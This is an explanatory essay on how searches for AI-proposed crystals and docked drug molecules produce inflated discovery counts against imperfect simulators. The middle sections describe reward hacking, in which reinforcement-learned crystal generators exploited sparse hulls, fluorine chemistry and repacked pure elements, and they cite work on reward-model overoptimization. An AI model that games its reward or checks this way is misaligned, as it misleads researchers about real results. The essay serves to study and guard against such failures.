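Smith and Winkler propose using Bayesian methods to adjust each estimate before anyone acts on it. In the normal case, the adjustment multiplies the score by the fraction above. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, mentions a separate paper from a year later that also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the spread of true values from the whole group of options. The arithmetic is easy, but it requires var(T) and var(E) for the candidates being scored. Both are uncertain for AI-proposed crystals, because DFT's errors were measured on compounds that chemists had already made.

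### Errors with heavy tails

If the score's errors are normally distributed, crystals with better scores are still better on average, but by less than the difference in scores. This depends on very large errors being extremely rare.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) is named after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Most of the paper concerns training language models, but two of its theorems apply to plain selection, where a selector accepts every item whose score is above a threshold. Each score is the sum of a true value and an independent error. The theorems describe the average true value of the accepted items as the threshold rises without limit.

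If the error has light tails, as a normal distribution does, and true values have no upper bound, the average true value of the selected items also rises without limit. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay. If the error has heavy tails and the true values have sufficiently lighter ones, the average falls back to that of the whole population, and selection achieves nothing, however high the winning scores are. An enormous score then most likely comes from an enormous error, because a good item with a moderately lucky error is even rarer.

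The effect can appear at the finite thresholds used in a real search, well before the limit. In the earlier pool, the standard deviation was 40 meV for true stability and 30 meV for error. Suppose one calculation in a thousand goes badly wrong, with an error whose standard deviation is 500 meV.

| Acceptance threshold (meV/atom better than average) | Share of accepted crystals with a failed calculation | Average true advantage of accepted crystals (meV/atom) |
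|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | about 75 |
| 200 | 92% | about 14 |

Doubling the threshold makes the accepted crystals much worse. An overseer who doubted the list and demanded a larger margin would therefore be selecting for failed calculations. A mixture of two normal distributions is not strictly heavy-tailed, but it behaves that way over this range. The light-tailed theorem also does not account for the limit on how stable a real compound can be, and any score beyond that limit must contain error.

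Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, networks that score the output of language models, and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. This is mildly encouraging for language models but is little evidence about crystals, where large errors do occur, such as the learned potentials' shared failure on silver perchlorate.

Both theorems also assume that the error is independent of the true value, which Kwa and colleagues say seems not to hold in practice. The size of a simulator's error is likely to depend on the crystal. Suppose half of the candidates resemble known compounds and the other half are chemically unfamiliar. Suppose also that the errors have a standard deviation of 15 meV in the familiar half and 60 meV in the unfamiliar half, and that true stability is distributed identically in both. Among crystals that score at least 100 meV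 better than average, nine in ten will come from the unfamiliar half, where the score is less reliable. Researchers looking for novel materials have a further reason to search that half.

### How rare stable crystals are

A simpler calculation needs no assumption about how the verifier's errors are distributed. Suppose 1% of a million candidate crystals are stable, and the verifier accepts 90% of the stable ones and only 2% of the unstable ones. Because there are 99 unstable candidates for every stable one, the verifier accepts 19,800 unstable crystals and 9,000 stable ones.

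Now the team widens the search to 10 million candidates. The nine million new ones come from less promising chemistry and contain no stable crystals, so the stable share falls to 0.1%.

| | 1 million candidates | 10 million candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Stable crystals in the pool | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Stable crystals accepted | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Unstable crystals accepted | 19,800 | 199,800 |
| Total accepted | 28,800 | 208,800 |
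| Precision (share of accepted crystals that are stable) | 31% | 4.3% |

The number of announced discoveries rose sevenfold while the number of real ones stayed the same, because the base rate, the share of candidates that are stable, fell. The verifier's two error rates are the same in both columns, so benchmarking it on a fixed test set would not reveal the difference.

A wider search does not have to lower precision. If the extra nine million had also been 1% stable, precision would have stayed at 31% and the number of real finds would have grown tenfold. Precision depends on how quickly the share of stable candidates falls as the search widens, and nobody can tell that from the number accepted.

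### A second check helps only if it fails differently

The natural response is to check the 28,800 accepted crystals again. Suppose the second check also accepts 90% of stable crystals and 2% of unstable ones. If its errors are independent of the first check's, it accepts 8,100 of the 9,000 stable crystals and 396 of the 19,800 unstable ones. Precision rises from 31% to 95%, and in the wider search from 4.3% to 67%.

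If the second check makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, all 28,800 pass again and precision stays at 31%, even though the team has used more computing time and become more confident in the results.

Most pairs of checks fall somewhere between these two cases. In the table below, some share of the first check's false positives have a cause that also makes them pass the second check every time, and the rest pass it at the usual 2% rate.

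| Share of false positives with a common cause | Stable crystals left | Unstable crystals left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,100 | 396 | 95% |
| A tenth | 8,100 | 2,336 | 78% |
| Half | 8,100 | 10,098 | 45% |
| All (identical checks) | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% |

Even with an overlap of only a tenth, about 2,000 unstable crystals remain that no further check of the same kind would remove.

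Checking a learned potential's predictions with DFT can catch errors that are the potential's own, but it will confirm every error the potential learned from DFT. Three potentials and PBE agreed on the same false structure of Na₂CN₂, but these were not four independent checks, because all four depended on PBE.

### What happened when chemists tested the top of the list

Chemists have made too few AI-proposed crystals to show how precision varies with rank. Drug discovery has better data. In molecular docking, a program fits each molecule in a virtual library into a protein's binding pocket and gives the fit an approximate score. These libraries have grown from millions of molecules to billions, and suppliers can make many of the molecules to order, so researchers have tested hundreds of high-scoring ones in the laboratory.

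Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023), in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, docked up to 1.7 billion molecules against three receptors. Scores at the top of the list improved steadily as the library grew, and the very best scores improved faster than the rest. Inspection showed that the molecules with these very best scores ranked highly because of flaws in the scoring function, not because they fit unusually well. Some were bent into strained shapes that the program did not penalize enough. Others had the wrong charges on their atoms, or hydrogen atoms in the wrong places. When the team docked 1.3 billion molecules against the sigma-2 receptor, over 98% of the top 100 had misplaced hydrogens, but such artifacts had almost disappeared beyond the top 100,000.

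In the paper's example, one molecule in 100,000 is an artifact of this kind, so a library of a million molecules contains 10 artifacts and a library of a billion contains 10,000. A laboratory that can test only 100 molecules, and picks those with the best scores, would waste 10 tests on the smaller library and all 100 on the larger.

These artifacts are hard to find in advance because they are rare. Before a large screen, researchers usually check that the program can tell known active molecules from decoys, but this check is unlikely to turn up a one-in-100,000 case. The flaws also differ from one protein to the next. Lyu and colleagues suggest testing molecules from across the ranking instead of only the very top, with 20 from the top 100, 20 from the next 900, and so on down to rank one million. In their simulations of large libraries, this cut the share of artifacts among the tested molecules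 from 100% to between 25% and 50%. It does not address ordinary overestimates, which occur throughout the ranking.

The alternative is to rescore the top of the list with a different method. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) did this for AmpC, a bacterial enzyme, using more detailed calculations of how strongly a molecule binds and how water affects it. The team then had 128 high-scoring molecules made and tested, including 39 that the second method had rejected. None of those 39 worked, while 51 of the other 89 did. Testing only the molecules that passed the second check would have raised the success rate from 40% (51 of 128) to 57% (51 of 89).

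This result is rare direct evidence that a check with different flaws is useful, and it exists only because the team tested molecules it expected to fail. But the test covered only one enzyme, and zero successes in 39 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%. The second method also sometimes rejects good molecules. According to the drug-discovery blog Practical Fragments (2024), the retrospective tests covered nine targets, and for three of them the method wrongly flagged one potent molecule.

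A second method can also differ from the first without being very accurate. In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) rescored docking lists for three proteins, each with 500 to 1,500 tested molecules, using AI models that predict the joint structure of a protein and a molecule. The confidence score from one of the models, AlphaFold 3, separated real hits from false ones less well than the docking score did. The correlations with experiment were modest but independent of docking's, so Kim and colleagues recommend combining the two methods.

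### Larger searches can still find better candidates

None of this means that larger libraries gave worse results overall. For AmpC the opposite happened. Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, compare three campaigns, in which the share of tested molecules that worked rose with the size of the library:

| Library size | Molecules tested | Share that worked |
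|---|---|---|
| 99 million | 44 | 2% |
| 1.7 billion | 1,521 | 25% |
| 13.2 billion | 241 | 37% |

The first figure is weak, since 2% of 44 molecules is a single molecule. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025), which reported the 1.7 billion-molecule campaign, put the improvement over the smaller library at only twofold, so the two papers probably count hits differently. It also found that hit rates stabilized only after several hundred tests. A comparison of the two larger campaigns is more convincing. Mailhot and colleagues took 187 molecules from each and found that 27 from the larger library and 11 from the smaller inhibited the enzyme at low concentrations (an inhibition constant below 13 micromolar).

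Results for another protein are similar but based on less evidence. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* reports more potent molecules from a library of 2.6 billion than from one of 7 million, with the caveat that the team tested only 34 molecules from the smaller library.

The two sets of findings are consistent if docking makes both kinds of error. Most of its errors seem to be light-tailed, so the top scorers from a larger library include enough better molecules, not just luckier ones, to raise the hit rate. A few errors are enormous, and molecules with these errors dominate the very best scores. In Mailhot and colleagues' experience, artifacts start to appear above about the best one in a million. They drew their 241 molecules from the best one in 250,000, after restricting the docking to negatively charged molecules, the only kind that AmpC is known to bind well. They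 also filtered the results and selected molecules by hand. They therefore achieved the higher hit rates with a large library combined with a good deal of expert knowledge about one familiar enzyme.

Researchers could look for the same boundary in crystal searches by making compounds from across the ranking, including some with unremarkable scores. If the success rate rose with the predicted margin but fell at the extreme, they would have reason to distrust the largest margins.

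### Trying again until something passes

An AI system can also widen a search by making repeated attempts at one problem. Suppose a chemical formula has no stable structure, and the verifier wrongly accepts 2% of the unstable structures proposed for it. If its errors were independent, 100 attempts would produce at least one false discovery 87% of the time. Errors on different arrangements of the same atoms are partly shared, so the true figure would differ, but repeated attempts will still produce some false discoveries.

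Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this in programming in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). Language models wrote solutions to standard exercises and could keep trying until one passed the exercise's own incomplete tests. The researchers then ran the accepted programs through much more thorough tests that the models had not seen.

Repeated attempts cannot raise accuracy above the share of accepted programs that are correct. If 80% of the programs that pass the tests are correct, even unlimited computing power cannot raise accuracy above 80%. Weaker models had lower limits because a larger share of their passing programs were wrong. For several of them, the limit was below the accuracy that GPT-4o, a stronger model, reached with a single attempt and no tests.

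More attempts could even make the results worse. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even with no charge for computing. Most of the exercises were either easy or hard. The models solved the easy ones within a few attempts, so later attempts went to hard ones, where a passing program was more likely to be wrong. The search therefore creates the same base-rate problem as it uses up the easy exercises.

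The models in these experiments are now old, and the best number of attempts varied considerably among them. A current model would probably solve most of the exercises on the first attempt. But the ceiling follows from arithmetic, so it applies to any system that resubmits candidates to a verifier with false positives. In materials discovery, the penalty for a false positive is also substantial, because somebody may spend days trying to make the compound.

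### Whether this is reward hacking

In AI safety, reward hacking means scoring well on a reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. The term describes GNoME only loosely. GNoME's networks learned to predict DFT energies and only filtered candidates that separate procedures had generated. Google DeepMind did not train GNoME by reinforcement learning on a stability reward, so no part of the system learned to propose crystals whose stability DFT overestimates.

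Selection alone was enough to create the risk of an inflated count. GNoME also had one feedback loop that could have strengthened the effect, since accepted crystals became templates for the next round of swaps. If PBE scored a template too favourably, it may well have done the same for chemically related crystals, for the same reason. But this feedback is much weaker than reinforcement learning, which adjusts the generator to produce more of whatever scores well.

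## What reinforcement learning does to a simulated stability reward

Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself, so it can fill the output with a kind of crystal that the simulator scores too highly, even if the original generator hardly ever produced it. In *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on a simulated stability reward and recorded each way the score rose without the materials getting better. They changed the reward after each failure, and several of the changes led to a new failure.

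### How the training works

The generator, OMatG, starts with atoms at random positions in a random repeating box, with each atom's element masked. Over 63 small steps, a neural network moves the atoms and reshapes the box. During these steps, the program also draws each atom's element at random from probabilities the network predicts. Prakash and colleagues started from a version that had been trained to imitate MP-20, a dataset of known crystals, with no reward for stability.

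They then used group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method. The "policy" is the model under training. It generates a group of 16 crystals from the same starting noise, which differ because each step involves chance. A program scores each crystal and compares it with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes the choices behind crystals with a positive advantage more likely and the choices behind the others less likely. For each choice of element, let q be its new probability divided by its old one. The update maximizes the smaller of two products, q × advantage and the same product with q limited to the range 0.8 to 1.2, so making a good choice more than 20% likelier in one round does not increase the result. A separate penalty discourages large departures from the original generator. A full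 run has 750 rounds of 64 crystals, 48,000 in all, and takes about eight hours on one graphics processor.

Earlier generators of this type trained with reinforcement learning fixed the elements in advance, treated them as continuous quantities, or decoded them from a compressed representation. In OMatG, the probability of each element choice has an exact formula, so the reward directly influences which elements the model chooses.

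### What the final reward measures

Before scoring a crystal, the program relaxes it for up to 100 steps with UMA, the learned potential that Mok and colleagues tested on oxides. Without this step, the score would mostly measure how far the raw structure was from its energy minimum. Almost every structure would also count as new, since at most 0.2% of raw structures match a known crystal, compared with 4 to 13% after relaxation.

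| Term | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Energy above hull according to UMA | 0 on or below the hull, falling to −1 at 1 eV/atom above it |
| Creativity | Novelty (no match in MP-20) and uniqueness (no earlier match in the batch) | 1 for both, 0 for neither, partial credit for one |
| Repetition discount | How many of a group's 16 crystals share a composition | 1 for up to three, falling to 0 at six |
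| Diversity bonus | How much the crystal's composition helps the batch match the range in MP-20 | 0 to 1, with a weight of 0.4 |

If no composition repeats too often, the reward is stability + creativity + 0.4 × diversity. Repetition pulls the first two terms toward a penalty value of −1. A new crystal on the hull scores only 0.05 more than an equally new one 50 meV per atom above the hull, whereas novelty and uniqueness together are worth a full point.

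### Five rewards that failed

The first reward favoured crystals that moved little during relaxation. But a crystal in a local minimum moves little even if its energy is very high, and training produced nearly motionless structures with implausible energies.

The second rewarded low formation energy. Over 350 rounds, the share of crystals containing fluorine rose from 14% to 91%, and the share containing ytterbium rose from 1% to 73%. The median formation energy reached −2.31 eV per atom, which looks extremely stable. But the median crystal was 1.08 eV per atom above the hull, because the phases competing with the new fluorides were even more strongly bound.

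Prakash and colleagues therefore switched to the energy above hull, at first without a lower limit. A crystal 500 meV below the hull now scored better than one 100 meV below it, so the least believable results earned the highest rewards. The policy drifted to a narrow family of lithium-oxygen compositions that UMA places far below its own hull. They attribute this to errors in the potential and to the small number of competing phases in that region. They then clipped the score at zero, so that a crystal below the hull earns no more than one on it. The final reward also penalizes any crystal more than 100 meV per atom below the hull, because they take such a value as a sign that the potential has failed.

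With the clipped score, the policy could still score well wherever the hull had few phases, just as the invented compound A₂B did when AB was missing from the database. The share of crystals containing fluorine rose from 11% to 59%, and the output included oxygen-fluorine compounds such as F₁₇O₃. The median number of reference phases near the hull fell to three. The paper calls a hull sparse if fewer than 12 reference phases lie within 1 meV per atom of it. To fix the problem, training was changed to give crystals with sparse hulls an advantage of zero and exclude them from their group's average.

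Abstaining on crystals with sparse hulls caused the fifth failure. Suppose three crystals in a group of four have rewards of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and the fourth is on a sparse hull. The first three have advantages of about 1.0, 0.3 and −1.4, and the fourth has an advantage of zero, so training makes the third crystal less likely but never penalises the fourth. Over one run, the share of crystals on sparse hulls rose from 19% to 58%. Nearly all of the increase was pure elements in new arrangements, such as magnesium atoms in a face-centred cubic packing.

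These repacked elements pass the usual tests for metastability, uniqueness and novelty because their energy is close to that of the ordinary element and no reference crystal has the same packing. Repacked magnesium is not a new compound, yet such structures made up 53.5% of the run's mSUN set, the structures that pass all three tests. The evaluation code that comes with MatterGen, Microsoft's crystal generator, accepted 16 of the first 20 repackings the team submitted.

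About 6 in every 1,000 crystals from the original generator were single-element structures that counted toward mSUN, compared with 242 after reinforcement learning. A second version, pretrained on a dataset about 20 times larger, went from none to 104 per 1,000 with an earlier form of the reward. Selection could not have caused the second increase, because that version made almost no such structures before reinforcement learning.

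The last repair gives every single-element crystal a stability score of −1, and the share of single-element structures in the mSUN set fell to 0.4%. Prakash and colleagues also tried penalizing every crystal on a sparse hull, which stopped the repackings too but lowered the total yield by about a quarter.

### Why staying close to the original model was not enough

AI researchers had already studied this problem in language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimized language models against an imperfect imitation of a reference score. The imitation's score kept rising, but the reference score rose and then fell. Prakash and colleagues cite later work that found overoptimization in diffusion models, which generate images and crystals by removing noise step by step. They also cite work, including Kwa and colleagues' paper on heavy-tailed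 errors, showing that overoptimization can persist despite a penalty for departing from the original model.

In the crystal experiment, the team tried to curb the drift toward fluorine with a penalty that tied the policy's element choices to those of the original generator, but the fluorine share still rose from 12% to 60%. When training abstained on sparse hulls, the share fell from 12% to 7%. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it contains no information about which hulls are reliable.

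Such a penalty can still be necessary. In *Accelerating inverse materials design using generative diffusion models with reinforcement learning*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that training without one could fail altogether, because the model moved so far from its original state that the crystals it generated no longer made chemical sense.

Nobody has yet plotted the equivalent of Gao and colleagues' curve for this crystal generator. Doing so would require DFT calculations at regular intervals during training. Prakash and colleagues ran DFT on samples from several finished or intermediate designs, so their results cannot show whether true quality peaked and then declined within a run.

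### What the repaired reward achieved

With all the repairs in place, mSUN rose from 13.4% to 45.5%. The score comes from LeMat-GenBench, which counts a crystal as metastable if at least two of three learned potentials place it no more than 100 meV per atom above the hull. The benchmark checks novelty against about 5.3 million structures. The table is based on 2,500 crystals from each model. The third column excludes crystals on sparse hulls, using the percentages in the paper, and the last column counts only new crystals that were fully stable.

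| Model | mSUN | mSUN on well-populated hulls | Stable, unique and novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original OMatG | 336 (13.4%) | about 263 | 8 |
| Best of 47,795 samples from original OMatG | 192 (7.7%) | 192 | 72 |
| Trained with composition frozen | 245 (9.8%) | about 215 | 9 |
| Trained without the single-element penalty | 939 (37.6%) | about 344 | not reported |
| Trained with the final reward | 1,138 (45.5%) | about 871 | 7 |

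The headline score, mSUN, can be misleading. In the run without the single-element penalty, it was 2.8 times the original generator's, but the count on well-populated hulls was only 1.3 times as high. With the final reward, both measures more than tripled, so most of that gain does not depend on sparse hulls.

Training did not increase the number of fully stable new crystals, which went from eight to seven. A likely reason is the scale of the reward, which gives the policy little extra reward for closing the last 50 meV. Training also raised the share of the model's output that failed the benchmark's basic structural checks from 6% to 30%, though the mSUN figure already counts these as failures.

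Prakash and colleagues use the two controls to argue that most of the gain came from training the choice of elements. In the first, they drew 47,795 crystals from the original generator, about as many as a training run uses, and kept the 2,500 with the best stability scores. The mSUN was low because only 11.5% of the valid structures were novel. This shows that ranking by stability alone mostly finds known crystals, but it is a weak test of selection in general. If 13.4% of the samples were mSUN structures, the pool contained about 6,400 of them, more than enough to fill all 2,500 places, so a selector that also checked novelty could have done far better. An advantage of training is that the improved generator can keep producing candidates at the higher rate.

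In the second control, the policy could change only the positions and the box. This control also omitted the creativity and diversity terms, because all the crystals in a group had the same composition. It therefore changed two things at once, but the missing creativity term probably matters less, since training the element choices without it still reached 39.3%.

The accepted chemistry also changed. Across all valid crystals, the average formation energy rose from −733 to −55 meV per atom, while the average energy above hull fell from 192 to 70. The difference between the two is the average depth of the hull below the pure elements, which shrank from about 925 to 125 meV per atom. With a hull that shallow, even a crystal whose atoms gain no energy by combining is on average only about 125 meV per atom above it, close to passing the 100 meV test. The final model's crystals include many mixtures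 of metals, such as Cu₃Zn₁₇ and Nd₈TmY. A fixed threshold is easier to meet in weakly bound chemistry, though the paper does not describe this as an exploit and some of these alloys may be real.

### What agreement with DFT establishes

The stability scores in both the reward and the benchmark come from learned potentials, so Prakash and colleagues checked 88 crystals with DFT. On well-populated hulls, UMA and DFT differed by an average of 16 meV per atom, and in 63 of 67 cases they agreed on whether the crystal was metastable.

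Those 67 crystals come from several models, and only 22 are from the final one. UMA and DFT agreed on 20 of the 22, but the sample is so small that the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 99%. The average difference between UMA and DFT was also larger for the final model, at 26 meV per atom, and two crystals accounted for about half of the total difference. One of them, Co₁₀Ho, counts as an agreement even though UMA placed it 101 meV above the hull and DFT placed it 283 meV above, because both values exceed the threshold.

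The other 21 crystals were on sparse hulls. UMA and DFT agreed on 19 of them, with an average difference of 20 meV per atom. But the DFT hull is missing the same competing phases, so researchers can't determine whether the crystals are stable until they identify those phases and calculate their energies.

Seven of the 21 were repacked single elements, the product of the fifth failure. DFT placed six of the seven within about 20 meV per atom of the hull, in agreement with UMA. Nearly all of them passed the check because their energies were correct, but they should not have been counted as new materials.

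Agreement with DFT is good evidence that the final model's score does not depend mainly on errors in UMA. What happened with the lithium-oxygen compositions shows that such dependence was a real danger. But the DFT calculations used PBE, with a Hubbard U where the Materials Project's settings call for one, so they cannot reveal PBE's errors. They also do not test whether anyone could make the crystals.

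### How much the reward overlaps with the benchmark

Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that their reward and the benchmark share several parts. The creativity term rewards novelty and uniqueness, two of the three components of mSUN. UMA supplies the reward's stability score and is also one of the benchmark's three potentials. The reward and the benchmark also use hulls from the same reference data.

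The paper measures the effect of the creativity term by comparing the final result with a run that lacked it. The run without the term raised mSUN from 13.4% to 39.3%, which is about 80% of the total gain. The benchmark's novelty test is also harder to pass than the reward's because it uses a far larger collection of known crystals.

This answers the concern about novelty and uniqueness, but the stability tests still overlap with the reward. A crystal counts as metastable if UMA and at least one other potential classify it that way, and potentials can share errors, as 12 of them did on silver perchlorate. The DFT checks are the only stability test that played no part in the reward, and they also use hulls built from the same reference data.

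### Other reinforced crystal generators

The best-known failure in other projects is a collapse onto a few compositions. *Guiding Generative Models to Uncover Diverse and Novel Crystals via Reinforcement Learning* (Park and Walsh, 2025) presents Chemeleon2, which also uses GRPO but works on a compressed numerical representation of each crystal, which a separate decoder turns into atoms. When Park and Walsh removed the diversity term from the reward, the outputs converged on nearly identical compositions with slightly different unit cells and atomic positions. Each variant counted as unique and novel, so the policy could receive the full reward many times for essentially one material.

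With the diversity term restored, Chemeleon2's mSUN rose from 15.9% to 61.3% by Park and Walsh's own measure. The 61.3% is not comparable with OMatG's 45.5%, because it comes from a model trained on a larger dataset and a test that scored crystals without relaxing them. Park and Walsh validated their potential by showing that its errors against DFT stayed below 100 meV per atom among metastable crystals, but that limit is as large as the metastability threshold. The share of unique crystals fell from 99.4% to 88.7%, which they describe as a subtle form of the same collapse.

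Prakash and colleagues ran the released Chemeleon2 model for MP-20 through LeMat-GenBench and then retrained it with their own reward:

| Model | mSUN | mSUN on well-populated hulls | Stable, unique and novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemeleon2, own reward | 915 (36.6%) | about 843 | 36 |
| Chemeleon2, OMatG's final reward | 1,093 (43.7%) | about 1,070 | 52 |
| OMatG, own final reward | 1,138 (45.5%) | about 871 | 7 |

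Which model looks best depends on the measure. OMatG has the highest mSUN, but the retrained Chemeleon2 is clearly ahead on the other two measures. These are single runs, so some of the difference could be chance.

In the reverse exchange, Chemeleon2's reward raised OMatG only to 18.6%, and single-element crystals made up 4.1% of the resulting mSUN set, compared with 1.0% for Chemeleon2 itself. Chemeleon2's decoder rarely produces such crystals, so there was little need for its reward to penalize them. The same reward can fail when used with a less constrained generator such as OMatG.

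Chen and colleagues' MatInvent uses stability as a filter rather than a reward. It relaxes each crystal with a learned potential and keeps only those that are new, unique and less than 100 meV per atom above the hull. It then rewards those crystals based on another property, such as density. A crystal gets no extra reward for being far below the hull, but sparse hulls could still let unstable crystals through.

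Chen and colleagues report that the variety of compositions fell but did not collapse completely, partly because the training reused past high-scoring crystals to speed up learning. They countered the loss of variety by reducing the reward for compositions that had already appeared several times, which had almost no effect on how quickly the model reached its target.

*CrystalGRPO* (2026) applies the same kind of training to the narrower task of finding a structure for a fixed composition. Its reward can use energy, recovery of a known target structure, or both. Because the user chooses the composition, the model cannot drift to lithium-oxygen compounds or pure elements, but it also cannot search for new compositions.

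### When learned predictions hold up

Optimizing against a learned model does not always produce false successes. *LLEMA* (Abhyankar, Kabra and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model proposes crystals, learned models predict their properties, and the best and worst results go into the next prompt. When the team checked 150 successful candidates with DFT, 144 met their targets.

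LLEMA optimized less strongly against its learned models than reinforcement learning would have. The language model's weights never changed, and the targets were broad, such as a band gap (the energy needed to free an electron to carry current) of at least 2.5 eV for one type of semiconductor. LLEMA also looked up each candidate in the Materials Project before using a learned model, and many of the values stored there come from DFT. The paper does not report how many of the 150 candidates had such values.

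The 150 came from four of LLEMA's 14 tasks, where candidates that met the property targets often did not count as stable. In one of the four, a search for materials that turn vibrations into electricity, 63% of candidates met the targets, but only about 3% also counted as stable.

Abhyankar and colleagues repeated the search with random noise added to every prediction, and 141 of 150 candidates still met their targets under DFT. This shows that LLEMA tolerates small random errors. But the noise was different each time, so the search could not learn to favour it, whereas training could move toward the lithium-oxygen error because that error was consistent.

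One of MatInvent's tests was to find electrical insulators with both a wide band gap and a high dielectric constant, a measure of how strongly a material responds to an electric field. Chen and colleagues trained the generator on learned predictions, ranked its output by the product of the two predicted properties and checked 200 structures with DFT. Over 95% had the required band gap, but only about 20% had the required dielectric constant, and 17 met all three of the task's criteria. Chen and colleagues suggest that the dielectric model's poor accuracy caused the low success rate. Even with this inaccurate reward, training clearly improved the product of the two properties over the original generator, as measured by DFT.

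## Disorder, duplicates and the test of whether a crystal is new

A crystal can pass every energy check and still be one that chemists have already made. To rule this out, programs compare each candidate with a database of known crystals. But a DFT calculation puts exactly one element on each site, while in many real compounds two elements share a site at random. A known disordered compound can therefore appear among the candidates as an ordered crystal that matches nothing in the database.

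### How a program decides that a crystal is new

The program needs a reference set and a rule for when two crystals count as the same. Many projects use StructureMatcher, a tool in the open-source library pymatgen. It reduces both crystals to their smallest repeating box, scales them to equal volume and checks whether one fits over the other. By default, the edges of the boxes may differ by up to 20%, the angles by up to 5 degrees, and the atomic positions by up to 0.3 times the typical spacing. If every atom then lands on an atom of the same element, the crystals match. A candidate that matches nothing in the reference set counts as novel.

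Loose tolerances merge crystals that are different, while tight ones count the same crystal twice. Negishi and Walsh (2026), in *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials*, compared the test and training crystals in MP-20, the dataset behind many crystal generators. They found that 5.4% of the test crystals duplicated a training crystal, and halving every tolerance only lowered the figure to 4.2%. These duplicates are a fault in the benchmark, because a model can reproduce them by memorizing its training data.

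The choice of reference set can matter far more. *Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database* (Song, Pang and Cheng, 2026) merged 55 databases into a collection of 14.6 million distinct crystals and checked nine sets of proposed crystals against it. The nine included GNoME's list, the output of several generators and two sets made by simpler methods. When the reference was the Materials Project alone, at least 97.9% of every set had no structural match. That was true even of a set made by random enumeration, so the figure doesn't measure how good a generator is.

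With all 55 databases, the share of crystals with a structural match ranged from 3.3% for GNoME to 29.2% for CrystaLLM, a language model that writes crystal structures as text. Adding databases had a larger effect on composition matches. The Materials Project alone contained the compositions of 11.8% of CrystaLLM's crystals, and the 55 databases together contained 99.8%.

However, a match in a bigger reference set may mean only that another program proposed the crystal first, not that a chemist has made it. About 14.2 million of the 14.6 million crystals come from computational databases.

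Even the experimental records that programs use are incomplete. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) screened out known compounds, mainly using the databases' own labels, and then tried to make 34 predicted ones. A more thorough literature search later found earlier reports of three of the compounds they had made. One of these, YSnCu, was already in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), but the Materials Project had labelled it "theoretical".

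### Why a disordered compound looks like a new one

X-ray measurements of a disordered compound give an average, such as a site that is half tantalum and half chromium. A standard DFT calculation needs a definite element on each site, so researchers use a larger repeating cell and assign an element to each site in it. Four atoms of each metal can be arranged on eight sites in 70 ways, although symmetry makes many of these equivalent. Each distinct arrangement is an ordered crystal with its own energy, and an ordinary matcher treats it as different from the disordered compound and from the other arrangements.

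*Learning Crystallographic Disorder* (Jakob, Walsh and colleagues, 2025) reports that 47% of the ICSD's entries have some form of disorder, including sites that are only partly filled. Elements that share a site are mostly chemically similar, such as two rare-earth metals. This similarity also makes element swapping a sensible way to propose crystals. GNoME sometimes swapped only some of an element's atoms, which can put two similar elements on sites that were equivalent in the original crystal, where real atoms are especially likely to mix.

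Heat favours mixing because there are far more random arrangements than ordered ones. At a given temperature and pressure, the most stable form is the one with the lowest free energy, which is roughly its energy minus temperature times entropy. If a fraction x of the shared sites holds one element and the rest holds another, completely random mixing contributes

entropy per shared site = −k [x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)]

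where k is Boltzmann's constant, 0.086 meV per kelvin. For an equal mixture this comes to 0.060 meV per kelvin. In an oxide with two oxygen atoms for every metal atom, only a third of the atoms are on shared sites, so mixing lowers the free energy by about 6 meV per atom at room temperature and 25 meV at 1,000 °C.

Suppose the best ordered arrangement has an energy 15 meV per atom below that of the random mixture. DFT correctly predicts that the ordered crystal is more stable at absolute zero, but above roughly 480 °C the disordered one is more stable. A chemist who heats the ingredients to 1,000 °C will get the disordered compound.

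Slow cooling could in principle restore the order, but atoms in a solid may move too slowly at the temperatures where order is favoured. Di Gianluca and colleagues melted their ingredients in an electric arc, a method in which the sample cools quickly. In one product, Hf₂MoIr, the molybdenum and iridium atoms were mixed instead of ordered, and remained so after a week at 1,000 °C. The predicted order may be stable only at lower temperatures, or not at all.

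### MatterGen's tantalum-chromium oxide

The best-documented dispute over disorder in a generated crystal is about TaCr₂O₆, the compound Microsoft used to demonstrate MatterGen in the laboratory. The team asked for a material with a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of 200 gigapascals (GPa), and MatterGen generated TaCr₂O₆ with tantalum and chromium on separate sites. Microsoft's January 2025 announcement, *MatterGen*, reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had made this "novel material", with the caveat that the two metals were disordered. The disordered version, written Ta₁/₃Cr₂/₃O₂, has the same proportions of elements but only one kind of metal site.

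The team already knew about the general problem. In the paper's *Peer Review File*, a referee objected that a material is not novel just because it is missing from a reference set. The team responded by adding 117,700 disordered ICSD structures to the reference set and writing a new matcher. The matcher uses rules about which elements mix easily to test whether two crystals could be ordered versions of the same disordered compound. The referee then supported publication, and Microsoft publicly released the matcher with the January 2025 announcement.

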